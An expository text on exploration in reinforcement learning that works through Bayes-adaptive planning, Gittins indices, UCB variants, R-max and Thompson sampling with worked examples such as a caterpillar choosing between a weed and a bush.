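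In their example, a controller tries to hold a quantity near zero while random kicks of size 1 arrive with an unknown probability. After m steps with a kick and n without, three numbers describe the whole situation: the current quantity, m and n. The controller learns the same thing whatever it does, so it has no reason to explore. But the same equation applies when some actions are more informative than others, and then exploration follows from it.

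J. J. Martin developed the approach in his 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. Later researchers commonly cite it together with Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*, whose subtitle includes "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes". Duff and Barto had earlier written, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, that for anyone willing to take a Bayesian view, Bellman and Kalaba had already resolved the conflict between exploration and exploitation in principle. The remaining difficulty was computing the solution.

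### A caterpillar on a weed

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the theory with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed next to a bush. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but 10% of the time the bush is better. Eating the weed yields a reward of 21 per step. Moving between the two plants takes one step and reduces the reward by 5. The bush yields 150 per step if it has food and 0 if it doesn't, so the caterpillar can find out which is true with a single bite.

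A bite of the bush is worth 15 on average, and a bite of the weed is worth 21. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280. A caterpillar that had to commit to one of these plans would stay on the weed at any discount factor.

But it can go to the bush, take one bite and then decide. If it finds food, it stays. If it finds none, it pays another 5 to go back and eats the weed from then on. The expected total is

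−5 + γ [ 0.1 × 150/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × (−5γ + 21γ²/(1 − γ)) ],

which is about 600 when γ is 0.95. The extra 320 over moving for good is the value of being able to return. Put another way, the trip gains about 2,425 if the bush has food and loses about 69 if it is empty, so at this discount factor it would be worth making even if the chance of food were only 3%.

Repeating the calculation for other discount factors gives:

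| Discount factor | Average number of steps | Stay on the weed | Try the bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 105 | 101 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 140 | 154 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 210 | 264 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 420 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,100 | 3,309 |

Setting the two values equal and multiplying by (1 − γ) gives 23.4γ³ − 4.5γ² + 20γ − 26 = 0, whose solution is γ ≈ 0.815. If γ is lower than this, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never visits the bush, even if the bush is full of food. With a higher γ it goes at once, because it would learn nothing by waiting on the weed.

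### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a hyperstate into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing, V(⟨s, h₀⟩), where h₀ is the initial history. The value of information is the rest:

value of information = V(⟨s, h⟩) − V(⟨s, h₀⟩).

With a discount factor of 0.95, being on the weed has a value of opportunity of 600, because an uninformed caterpillar there would go and try the bush. On the bush the value is 637 because the caterpillar has already made the trip, so the difference of 37 comes entirely from the caterpillar's position.

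To isolate the value of information, suppose the caterpillar could smell whether the bush had food without leaving the weed. Its expected return would rise from 600 to 2,845 if the bush had food and fall to 420 if it didn't. By this definition, bad news has a value of −180, but the smell is worth about +62 on average, so a caterpillar that cared only about food should give up as much as 62 for it. We get the same figure by multiplying the 90% chance of a wasted trip by the 69 that such a trip loses, because the smell can help only by preventing wasted trips.

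Watching a television that switches between channels at random has no such value. Each new picture makes the history longer, but it doesn't help the agent predict which actions will bring reward. After an hour of watching, the best plan and its expected return are the same as before, so V(⟨s, h⟩) equals V(⟨s, h₀⟩). If watching takes even one step that the agent could have spent eating, a Bayes-optimal agent won't watch. An agent that received an added reward for every failed prediction might never stop watching.

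Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from noise that no amount of data would remove. Their version of the BAMDP adds a reward for reducing uncertainty, and they prove that this reward fades as the agent becomes certain about its environment. The agent would therefore stop receiving this reward for watching random channels. But it could still receive it for watching a documentary about a place it will never visit, since it would learn something true. In the original BAMDP, the documentary has no more value than the noise, since both are non-instrumental information.

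### Paying for several steps before learning anything

A bandit player always learns something from the first pull of an unknown arm, but an agent in an MDP may have to take many actions that yield neither reward nor information before it reaches the one that does.

Suppose the bush is farther away and each step towards it has a reward of −5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the trip is worth 451 if the bush is four steps away, so the caterpillar should still go, even though it gives up four meals on the way and learns nothing until it takes a bite. If the bush is five steps away, the trip is worth 410, less than the 420 from staying. With a discount factor of 0.99, the caterpillar should go if the bush is up to 25 steps away.

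If each action received a bonus only for what the caterpillar learned immediately, the first step would receive none and the caterpillar would never leave the weed. The Bellman equation avoids this because the value of the bite counts towards the value of the position next to the bush, which counts towards the value of the position before that, and so on back to the weed. The same reasoning can justify walking down an unexplored corridor that turns out to be a dead end. Lidayan and colleagues point out that searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because it leaves a smaller area to search.

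An observer who sees an animal cross a long stretch of bare ground for no visible reward can't rule out reward maximisation without considering what the animal might have expected to find on the other side.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Duff and Barto consider a problem with two states and two actions. The agent knows the rewards but not the probability that each action, taken in each state, will leave it where it is. It can describe its beliefs about each of these four probabilities with a Beta distribution. A hyperstate consists of the physical state and four pairs of counts. If the agent starts with uniform priors, takes the first action in the first state and stays there, only one pair changes, from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

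At each step the agent has two actions with two possible outcomes each, so the number of histories grows by a factor of four. Histories that contain the same moves in a different order lead to the same beliefs, and merging them saves a great deal of work:

| Steps | Possible histories | Distinct hyperstates after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 264 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,625 |
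| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 128,094 |

Duff and Barto describe the growth in hyperstates as exponential, which is true of the unmerged histories. A computer can easily handle 128,094 hyperstates, but the number rises very quickly with the size of the problem. Ten states would barely describe a small room, yet with two actions, and any state able to follow any other, they give 20 possible results per step and about 10²⁶ histories after 20 steps. Merging helps much less here, because a run of 20 steps seldom repeats the same moves.

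Updating the beliefs can also take a lot of computation. The agent only needs to keep counts when the unknown probabilities are independent and have conjugate priors. If seeing food in one place changes the agent's expectations about other places, as it would in most real landscapes, the agent may need a lengthy approximate calculation for every hyperstate it considers.

One shortcut is to plan as if beliefs will never change. The agent averages over its posterior to get a single MDP, solves it, acts, updates its beliefs and repeats. *EUBRL*, a paper discussed below, calls this average the mean MDP. On its own, the shortcut leaves the caterpillar on the weed forever, since the average bush yields only 15.

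Duff and Barto proposed using the Gittins index to retain some of the value of information. Their method treats everything that happens between one visit to the current state and the next as a single pull of an arm, with one arm for each available action. It computes an index for each arm and takes the action with the highest index. The calculation has to hold the agent's behaviour in all other states fixed, so the result is only approximate. They reported no experiments.

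### Planning with sampled worlds

Instead of evaluating every hyperstate, a planner can simulate a limited number of possible futures and concentrate on the promising ones. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, developed a method of this kind called Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP. It builds a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions and results. Before each real action, it repeats four steps until its time runs out:

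1. It draws one complete MDP at random from the agent's current posterior and assumes, for this simulation only, that it is the true one.
2. Starting from the present hyperstate, it moves down the tree. At each point it picks the action with the highest sum of average simulated return and a bonus for actions it has seldom tried there, and the sampled MDP supplies the result.
3. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and continues with a simple, partly random policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining reward.
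4. It adds the simulation's return to the running average for every action along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens, updates its posterior and starts again. The bonus in the second step only directs the simulations. The agent doesn't receive it as a reward in the real world.

The planner accounts for learning without updating the agent's beliefs within a simulation. In the caterpillar's case, about 10% of the sampled worlds have food in the bush. (Guez and colleagues assume unknown transitions and known rewards, but the problem fits if a bite leads to either a "fed" state or an "unfed" one.) Every simulation that tries the bush starts with the same move and the same bite, then follows one branch if its world has food there and another if it doesn't. The planner comes to choose staying on the first branch and returning on the second,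 because those choices earn the most on average. With enough simulations, its estimate of the trip's value approaches 600.

Guez and colleagues proved that the method converges on the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. They also checked it against Gittins indices in bandit problems, where the right answer is known. Convergence was slow only when two choices were nearly equal in value. For example, when a safe arm gives a reward of 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95 and the posterior for the other arm is Beta(17,19), the correct choice is worth 10.088 and the wrong one 10.084.

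The hardest of the standard tests was a maze with 264 states, in which the agent has to collect flags and take them to a goal before it receives any reward. BAMCP earned an average of 965 over 20,000 steps. The best competitor run in the same study earned 671, and the best result quoted from earlier work was 818. In a much simpler problem with nine states, BAMCP barely led, with 387.6 against 386. It did well in the maze partly because it sampled only the parts of each imagined world that a simulation reached, which made planning 35 times faster.

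They also tested the agent on an infinite grid in which the locations of rewards followed a hidden pattern. The agent earned more when its prior matched how the grid was generated than when they swapped the prior's settings for rows and columns. A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only on average over the prior, so an agent with an inaccurate prior can plan perfectly and still explore in the wrong places.

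### Approximate planning in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods use neural networks to approximate the posterior and guide the search. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn the agent's history into an approximate belief. Its planner then simulates several possible futures in parallel, updating the belief along each one, and replaces unpromising futures with copies of better ones.

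De Vries and colleagues tested the planner on a small grid with uncertain rewards and on the problem of finding the best value of an unknown function. On the grid, more simulations and deeper planning clearly improved the results. On the function problem, more simulations made them slightly worse. They suggest that fewer simulations added useful randomness to the training data. Performance also levelled off quickly and then began to decline as training continued. The comparison method did not learn at all, possibly because they had tuned it poorly, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the planner compares with good alternatives. They describe the results as preliminary and small in scale.

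Other researchers have applied the BAMDP to other problems. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) uses it to plan from previously collected data and tests the method on simulated walking and hopping robots. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also works from previously collected data. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent maximises the probability of satisfying a formally stated requirement instead of a sum of rewards.

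None of this has made exact planning practical for large problems. *EUBRL* (2025) still describes full Bayesian planning as typically intractable and works with the mean MDP, re-solving it as the agent's beliefs change. A planner that holds its beliefs fixed while planning assigns no value to learning, so it needs another incentive to try what it doesn't know, usually a bonus for uncertainty.

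## Optimism under uncertainty: adding a bonus for what is unknown

One way to supply that incentive is for the agent to treat each option as if it were as good as it plausibly could be. An option then looks attractive if it has done well or if the agent has tried it so rarely that it might still be excellent. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, traces the approach to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins.

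### UCB1

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the best-known rule of this kind, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). It applies to arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = mean reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far on all arms together and n is the number on this arm.

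Suppose that after 100 pulls the agent has tried one arm 90 times, with a mean reward of 0.6, and another 10 times, with a mean of 0.4. The first arm's bonus is √(9.21/90) = 0.320, so its score is 0.920. The second arm's bonus is √(9.21/10) = 0.960, so its score is 1.360, and the agent pulls the second arm.

No arm's average reward can exceed 1, so a score of 1.360 is higher than any possible true mean. The bonus formula comes from a general inequality. After n pulls, the chance that an arm's true mean exceeds its observed mean by more than c is at most e^(−2nc²). With UCB1's bonus in place of c, this bound equals 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million at t = 100. The bonus is therefore large enough to allow for even very unlikely gaps between the true and observed means.

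If the second arm is as good as its score suggests, the agent has found something better. If not, further pulls keep its mean near 0.4 while its bonus shrinks. After 25 more pulls at that mean, its score is 0.925, just below the first arm's 0.928, and the agent returns to the first arm. A pessimistic mistake doesn't correct itself this way, because the agent stops pulling an arm it wrongly thinks is bad.

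Because ln t keeps rising, a neglected arm's score slowly climbs until the agent tries the arm again. So an agent that follows UCB1 never abandons an arm for good, whereas one that follows the Gittins index can.

### How much exploration low regret requires

Lai and Robbins also proved a limit on how little an agent can explore. Their result covers any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of the number of pulls T, whatever the arms are. This condition excludes a rule such as "always pull the first arm", which has no regret when that arm is best and a great deal when it isn't. For the rules it covers, the expected number of pulls of a worse arm a, divided by ln T, must in the long run be at least

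1 / KL(a, best arm).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the average evidence from one pull of arm a that it is not as good as the best arm. For arms that succeed 40% and 60% of the time, it is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081,

so the agent must pull the worse arm about 12.3 ln T times.

The logarithm arises because the agent must guard against bad luck. An arm with a true success rate of 60% could succeed on only 40% of its first n pulls, with probability roughly e^(−0.081n). An agent that then rejected the arm could lose reward on nearly all T pulls. To keep the expected loss small, it must reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes ln T / 0.081 pulls of that arm.

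The table compares this figure with UCB1, on the assumption that the observed means stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

| Total pulls | UCB1's pulls of the worse arm | UCB1's regret | 12.3 ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 6 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 26 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 62 | 114 |
| 1,000,000 | 656 | 131 | 170 |

In the first row, UCB1 explores less than the formula's minimum, which is possible because that minimum applies only in the long run. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, notes that even over long horizons it can overstate the regret an agent must incur. By the last row, UCB1 pulls the worse arm almost four times as often as the minimum.

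A later rule, kl-UCB, removes this excess. Its score is the highest success rate q for which n × KL(observed mean, q) is at most about ln t. Omitting a correction that the proof needs, the two arms above score 0.746 and 0.829. The agent still picks the less familiar arm, but neither score is above 1. Kaufmann reports that kl-UCB meets the Lai–Robbins limit exactly for a wide family of payoff distributions.

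A regret guarantee of this kind holds for any fixed set of arms, but the regret it allows depends on the gaps between their means. Other guarantees cover the worst possible gaps, which are intermediate in size. If two arms' means differ by only 0.0001, pulling the worse one 1,000 times adds just 0.1 to the regret, and if they differ by 0.5, the agent soon notices. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) explains that, with K arms, no rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT), and that UCB1 guarantees regret of at most √(KT ln T), apart from constant factors.

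### A bonus chosen by the designer

For any fixed set of arms, lower regret means higher reward. UCB1 and the Gittins approach differ in how they handle not knowing which set they face. Kaufmann distinguishes regret for one particular set of arms from regret averaged over a prior. The Bayes-optimal policy minimises the average, which is the same as maximising expected total reward under that prior. UCB1 uses no prior, and its guarantee covers sets of arms that a Bayesian agent would consider almost impossible.

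The Gittins bonus comes out of the calculation, whereas the UCB1 bonus was built into the rule, which was then proved to keep regret low.

UCB1's score doesn't depend on how many pulls remain. If the agent in the example has one pull left, and knows it, it still chooses the second arm and gives up an expected reward of 0.2 for information it can't use. A person who followed UCB1 would therefore explore even when exploring could gain them nothing. The rule is meant to earn reward, but the reward-only account says a reward maximiser should not explore in that case. The experiments discussed later test whether people add such bonuses.

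The Gittins index can do just as badly when judged by regret. In the earlier example, the agent had about a 28% chance of permanently abandoning an arm with an average reward of 0.8 for one with an average of 0.6, so its expected regret over 10,000 pulls is about 560. UCB1's regret for two arms with the same gap is about 62. The agent's choices are still optimal for expected discounted reward, which is what the Gittins index maximises.

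### Bonuses that fade as time runs out

The two approaches are much more similar when the agent maximises undiscounted reward over a known number of pulls. The finite-horizon Gittins index is the tie point calculated in the first section, such as 0.556 for an untried arm with two pulls left. Choosing the arm with the highest index is not always optimal when more than one arm is unknown.

When many pulls remain, this index behaves like a confidence bound. Kaufmann shows that it is close to kl-UCB's score with ln t replaced by

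ln((T − t) / n),

the logarithm of the remaining time divided by the number of times the agent has tried the arm. An arm with 4 successes in 10 pulls, in a game of 1,000 pulls, would have these scores:

| Pulls made | Pulls left | Score using time left | Score using time elapsed (kl-UCB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.804 | 0.873 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.725 | 0.886 |
| 980 | 20 | 0.585 | 0.888 |

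The last row is only a rough guide, because the approximation becomes less accurate near the end, but the direction of the change is right. The reward maximiser's bonus for a neglected arm shrinks to zero, while the bonuses in kl-UCB and UCB1 keep growing.

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, found the same pattern for rewards with normally distributed noise. With m pulls left and n already made, the bonus is close to √(2 ln(m/n) / n), apart from corrections that grow more slowly. He then proved that always choosing the arm with the highest index gives regret of the same order as UCB, provided the agent starts with a flat prior. The difficult part was handling the last pulls, when the bonus is too small to bring the agent back to a good arm that has given low rewards by chance. He showed that the agent will usually have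 pulled a nearly optimal arm often enough in the first half for its observed mean to be reliable.

For two arms, Lattimore extended the guarantee to the Bayes-optimal policy itself. So an agent that only maximises expected reward, with no bonus, can also have the low regret that designers of optimistic rules aim for. With a bad prior, it may still lose a lot of reward early on. If the prior strongly favours one arm, the agent may take a long time to discover that another is better, because it seldom collects the data that would correct the prior.

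Lattimore also gives a case with two pulls left in which the index picks the wrong arm. The first arm's unknown mean has a prior average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the second arm's has a prior average of 0.1 and a variance of 1/2. The index is 0.195 for the first arm and 0.213 for the second, so the index rule pulls the second. Pulling the first would give a higher expected total, 0.335 instead of 0.318. The rule gets this wrong because the index compares each arm with a hypothetical safe payment, but the agent's real alternative is the other arm.

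Designers have since built optimistic rules that use the horizon. Kaufmann describes MOSS, whose bonus depends on T/(Kn) and whose worst-case regret is of the best possible order, √(KT). *Optimally Confident UCB* (Lattimore, 2015) uses a bonus that balances the risk of underestimating an arm against the regret caused by too much optimism. For a given arm, this bonus shrinks as the end approaches.

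### How the rules compare in simulations

Lattimore simulated bandits with 2, 5 or 10 arms over 1,000 and 10,000 pulls. One arm was best and the others were all worse by the same amount, which he varied. The finite-horizon index clearly beat both UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks the arm that is best in a random draw from the agent's beliefs. In most cases it also slightly beat Optimally Confident UCB.

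With two arms and 2,000 pulls, he could also compute the Bayes-optimal policy accurately. The index rule's regret was almost the same as the optimal policy's across the gaps he tried. Optimally Confident UCB had lower regret in the worst case but higher regret in the long run. All the rewards in these tests had normally distributed noise with a known variance, so the tests don't show how the rules perform when the agent misjudges how noisy the rewards are.

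Kaufmann made a similar comparison for arms that either succeed or fail. She drew the success rates of two arms from a uniform distribution and repeated each game a million times. For games of up to 70 pulls, the index rule's average regret was very close to the Bayes-optimal policy's. She also tested games of 1,000 pulls with two pairs of arms, one with success rates of 5% and 15% and the other with 75% and 80%. The index rule did much better than the other methods on the first pair.

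She also examined average regret under a prior in much longer games. For K arms with uniform priors, no policy can keep this average from eventually growing at least as fast as

((K − 1)/(K + 1)) × (ln T)².

In simulations of up to 20,000 pulls with 5 to 20 arms, kl-UCB's average regret grew faster than the minimum rate. Replacing ln t with ln(t/n) or ln(T/n), which reduces the bonus for arms the agent has already tried often, brought the growth close to that rate. This change was suggested by the reward-maximising solution, and it brought kl-UCB, an optimistic rule, closer to that solution.

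The main obstacle is still computing the exact indices. Lattimore's method was practical only up to about 10,000 pulls, and filling its table took about 17 hours on eight processor cores. Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, instead estimate the discounted index from random simulations, with bounds on the error. They report that this method significantly outperformed Thompson sampling and a Bayesian version of UCB on one problem they devised, which suggests that an agent can gain from estimating the value of information instead of using a standard bonus.

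### Optimism in problems with states

When actions also change the agent's situation, an optimistic agent has to plan towards unknowns that may be several steps away. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max algorithm (2002) does this by dividing the actions available in each state into known ones, which the agent has tried at least a set number of times, and unknown ones. It assumes that every unknown action leads to the highest possible reward forever, and plans accordingly. The agent heads for the nearest attractive unknown, and either collects high rewards on the way or learns something. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-max behaves nearly optimally on all but a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

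R-max uses no prior, so it can send an agent on trips that are unlikely to be worthwhile, as the caterpillar from the previous section shows. Suppose one bite is enough to make the bush known, and the discount factor is 0.95. R-max assumes that the bush will yield 150 per step, so it sends the caterpillar there from as far as 34 steps away. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar, which knows that only 10% of bushes have food, goes no farther than four steps. From 34 steps away, the trip has an expected value of about −30, compared with 420 for staying on the weed. If the caterpillar makes that trip and finds the bush empty, it is too far from the weed for the return journey to be worthwhile.

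In 2009, Kolter and Ng proposed a smaller bonus that works with a prior. Their agent plans in the mean MDP but adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action it has tried n times. The bonus counts as reward during planning, so it also raises the value of the steps that lead to an untried action.

Without a bonus, planning in the mean MDP keeps the caterpillar on the weed. With the bush one step away, any β above about 7.4 sends it there. But the designer has to choose β, and the right value can depend on the prior. With β set to 20, the caterpillar would also go if the chance of food were only 2%, even though the trip wouldn't be worth making.

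Kolter and Ng proved that, with a suitable β, their agent performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. They also proved that neither a bonus that shrinks this quickly nor the Bayes-optimal policy can provide R-max's guarantee, because both can leave a good but improbable option untried forever.

Optimism can also guide an agent's simulations instead of its real actions, as in the tree search of Guez and colleagues. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) covers this use of optimism, which grew out of programs for playing Go.

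### When optimism wastes effort or does harm

UCB1 begins by trying every arm, which works poorly when there are more arms than pulls. Suppose a visitor has ten dinners in a city with at least ten restaurants, and each restaurant's chance of serving a good meal is drawn from a uniform distribution. Under UCB1 she eats at ten different restaurants and has five good meals on average. If she instead returns to each restaurant until it serves her a bad meal, then tries a new one, she averages about 6.5. *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications* (2008) also notes that some regret guarantees are meaningless unless there are more trials than arms.

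Noise can also make exploration useless. Suppose the mean rewards of two arms differ by about 1, but single rewards typically vary by 10. After ten pulls of one arm, its average reward still has a standard error of about 3.2, so a short game will end before the agent can tell which arm is better. Russo points out that the Gittins index accounts for both the noise and the time left, while an upper confidence bound can keep the agent exploring wastefully.

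Optimism can also lead an agent to ignore an action that reveals which arm is best but gives no reward itself, because even an optimistic estimate of that action's reward is zero.

The most serious problem arises when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose a forager has 100 days left on average and a familiar food worth 1 a day. An unfamiliar mushroom is worth 1.2 a day if it is safe and fatal if it isn't. A reward maximiser should eat it only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 5/6, since 5/6 × 120 = 100. An optimistic forager eats it as long as it might plausibly be safe. An optimistic agent can correct its mistakes only if it survives them and can still choose something else.

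R-max's guarantee doesn't prevent such a mistake, because the guarantee is relative to the best the agent could do from its current state. Once the agent has fallen into a pit with no way out, it does as well as possible from there, so the guarantee still holds. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the possible loss of all later reward before it acts, so it may leave a dangerous option unexplored, however uncertain that option is.

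## Thompson sampling: acting on a random draw from one's beliefs

An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one possible version of the world at random, giving a higher chance to versions it considers more likely, and acts as if that version were true. An optimistic agent instead assumes the best about each option. Thompson proposed the rule in a 1933 paper. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers then largely ignored it, though some rediscovered it independently, until two articles showed how well it worked in practice.

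### One draw at a time

For arms that either succeed or fail, the agent repeats three steps:

1. For each arm, it draws one success rate at random from its posterior for that arm.
2. It pulls the arm with the highest drawn rate.
3. It updates that arm's posterior with the result and discards the draws.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms and uniform priors. The agent has pulled arms A and B 1,000 times each, with 600 successes on A and 400 on B. It has pulled arm C only five times, with two successes. It estimates their success rates at about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43. The draws for A and B land close to these estimates, but the draws for C vary widely, and about 18% of them exceed the draw for A. So the agent pulls A about 82% of the time, C about 18% of the time and B almost never.

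These percentages are also the agent's probabilities that each arm is the best one, because the drawn rates come from its posterior. The rule is therefore also called probability matching. Exploration fades without a schedule, because the agent pulls an arm less often as the evidence against it grows. By contrast, an agent that usually takes the best-looking arm but picks at random on a fixed share of pulls would keep trying B as often as C.

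The agent has to draw a success rate for each arm, not an imagined result. Suppose it already knows that two arms succeed 60% and 40% of the time. Every draw then gives the true rates, so the agent always pulls the better arm. If it instead imagined one success or failure for each arm and pulled the arm with the better result, breaking ties at random, it would pull the worse arm 40% of the time forever.

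In the UCB1 example, with one arm tried 90 times and another 10 times, the agent was certain to pull the less familiar arm next. Under Thompson sampling with uniform priors, it does so just under 12% of the time.

### Regret guarantees

Kaufmann reports that Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for a wide family of payoff distributions, although the proofs cover only particular priors. This means that, in the long run, the agent pulls worse arms about as rarely as any rule with reliably low regret can.

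Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a bound that holds for any number of pulls T. It concerns regret averaged over the prior. With K arms and rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(½ × K × H × T),

where H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which arm is best. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if the agent is sure which arm is best, and ln K if it considers all K arms equally likely to be. For ten equally likely arms and 10,000 pulls, the bound is about 339, or 0.034 per pull.

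The proof shows that under Thompson sampling, a pull's expected regret can be large only if the agent also expects to learn a lot from it about which arm is best. Since H limits how much the agent can learn about this, it also limits the total regret. The agent never gives up on an arm while it might still be the best, so it avoids the permanent mistakes possible under the Gittins index.

Random draws can also be more realistic than optimism when one choice involves many unknowns. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that repeatedly shows 100 of its 1,000 items and learns which ones attract clicks. Over 20,000 rounds, average regret was about 1,223 with a version of UCB1 and 72 with Thompson sampling. The optimistic UCB1 agent valued each list as if all 100 items were as attractive as they could plausibly be, whereas a random draw rates some items high and others low. Tuning the bonus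 to this problem reduced the optimistic agent's regret to 115. In a smaller version with 50 items, 10 of them shown at a time, the tuned agent's regret was 160, lower than Thompson sampling's 183.

### Why it is not Bayes-optimal

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is best, without considering how much better it might be or how long the agent could benefit from finding out. If a safe arm pays 0.6 and an untried arm has a uniform prior, the rate drawn for the untried arm exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4, so the agent tries it 40% of the time.

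On the last pull, trying the arm gives up 0.1, since its average reward is only 0.5. The agent does this 40% of the time, so it loses 0.04 on average and gains information it can't use.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no final pull, the Thompson sampler explores too little. The uncertain arm's Gittins index is 0.7029, so the optimal agent tries it immediately. Until the Thompson sampler first tries that arm, it has only a 40% chance of doing so on each pull, so it takes the safe arm an average of 1.5 times first. Each pull of delay multiplies the benefit of trying the uncertain arm by 0.9. Even if the sampler behaved optimally after its first try, it would get on average only 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 87% of that benefit.

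The same mismatch continues as results come in:

| Record of the unknown arm | Chance that the Thompson sampler pulls it | Best choice on the last pull | Best choice with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 40% | Safe arm | Unknown arm |
| 1 success | 64% | Unknown arm | Unknown arm |
| 1 failure | 16% | Safe arm | Safe arm |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 35% | Safe arm | Unknown arm |
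| 7 successes, 7 failures | 21% | Safe arm | Safe arm |

Thompson sampling sometimes chooses an arm that offers both less expected reward and less information. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) describes an agent whose estimate for one arm is 1, with a standard deviation of 10, and whose estimate for a second is −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm has the higher expected reward and the greater uncertainty, so there is no reason to pull the second. A Thompson sampler still pulls the second arm 42% of the time, because under its beliefs that arm has a 42% chance of being better.

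Randomness does help an agent that decides from its beliefs alone and ignores time. Russo and Van Roy consider a known arm that succeeds half the time and an unknown one that succeeds either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. Suppose a fixed rule assigns one arm to each belief. If the rule assigns the known arm to some belief, an agent with that belief learns nothing, so it pulls the known arm forever. If the rule never assigns the known arm, the agent keeps pulling the unknown arm even when it is worse. Choosing at random avoids both problems. An agent that knows how many pulls remain can avoid them without randomness, by exploring more when it has longer to benefit.

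Someone who wants only extrinsic reward could therefore choose randomly in this way, even though it isn't the best way to get that reward. If people do choose this way, they should keep exploring in the last round of a game.

### Posterior sampling in problems with states

In a problem with states, the agent draws one complete Markov decision process from its posterior, finds the best policy for it and follows that policy for a whole episode. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Strens proposed this method in 2000 without analysing its regret. Later papers proved regret bounds for it, including *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013).

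The agent has to keep the same draw for the whole episode. Russo and colleagues show why with an agent that starts in the middle of a long row of positions and knows that there is a reward at one end, but not which end. If it draws "left" and keeps that draw, it reaches the left end within one episode and learns where the reward is. If it draws again at every step, it wanders back and forth. With the ends 20 steps away and 20 steps per episode, it reaches an end only if it draws the same direction 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 524,000.

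If the caterpillar from the section on Bayes-adaptive planning uses posterior sampling, it draws a world with food in the bush only 10% of the time. With the bush one step away and a discount factor of 0.95, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes immediately, while this one waits nine meals on average. When it does draw a world with food in the bush, it acts as if the food were certain, so it sometimes starts a trip that is too long to be worthwhile, as it would under R-max.

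Both errors arise because the agent knows everything within any single drawn world, so no action has value for the information it might provide. The tree search of Guez and colleagues avoids this by drawing many worlds before each action and looking for a policy that does well across all of them. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) therefore puts posterior sampling in a different category from Bayes-adaptive methods.

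Posterior sampling needs much less planning than a Bayes-adaptive method because the agent solves one ordinary decision problem per episode. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a version of posterior sampling can match the regret guarantees of optimistic methods in a wide range of larger problems, but leaves open how much computation the sampling takes. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an approximation intended for problems with too many states to list.

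### An action that reveals the answer but is never the best

A Thompson sampler takes only actions that might be the best, so it never takes one that is useful only for the information it provides. Suppose there are 100 buttons, numbered 1 to 100. One always pays 1, the others pay 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the winner. An extra button, number 0, pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning button. For example, a payment of 1/74 means that button 37 wins.

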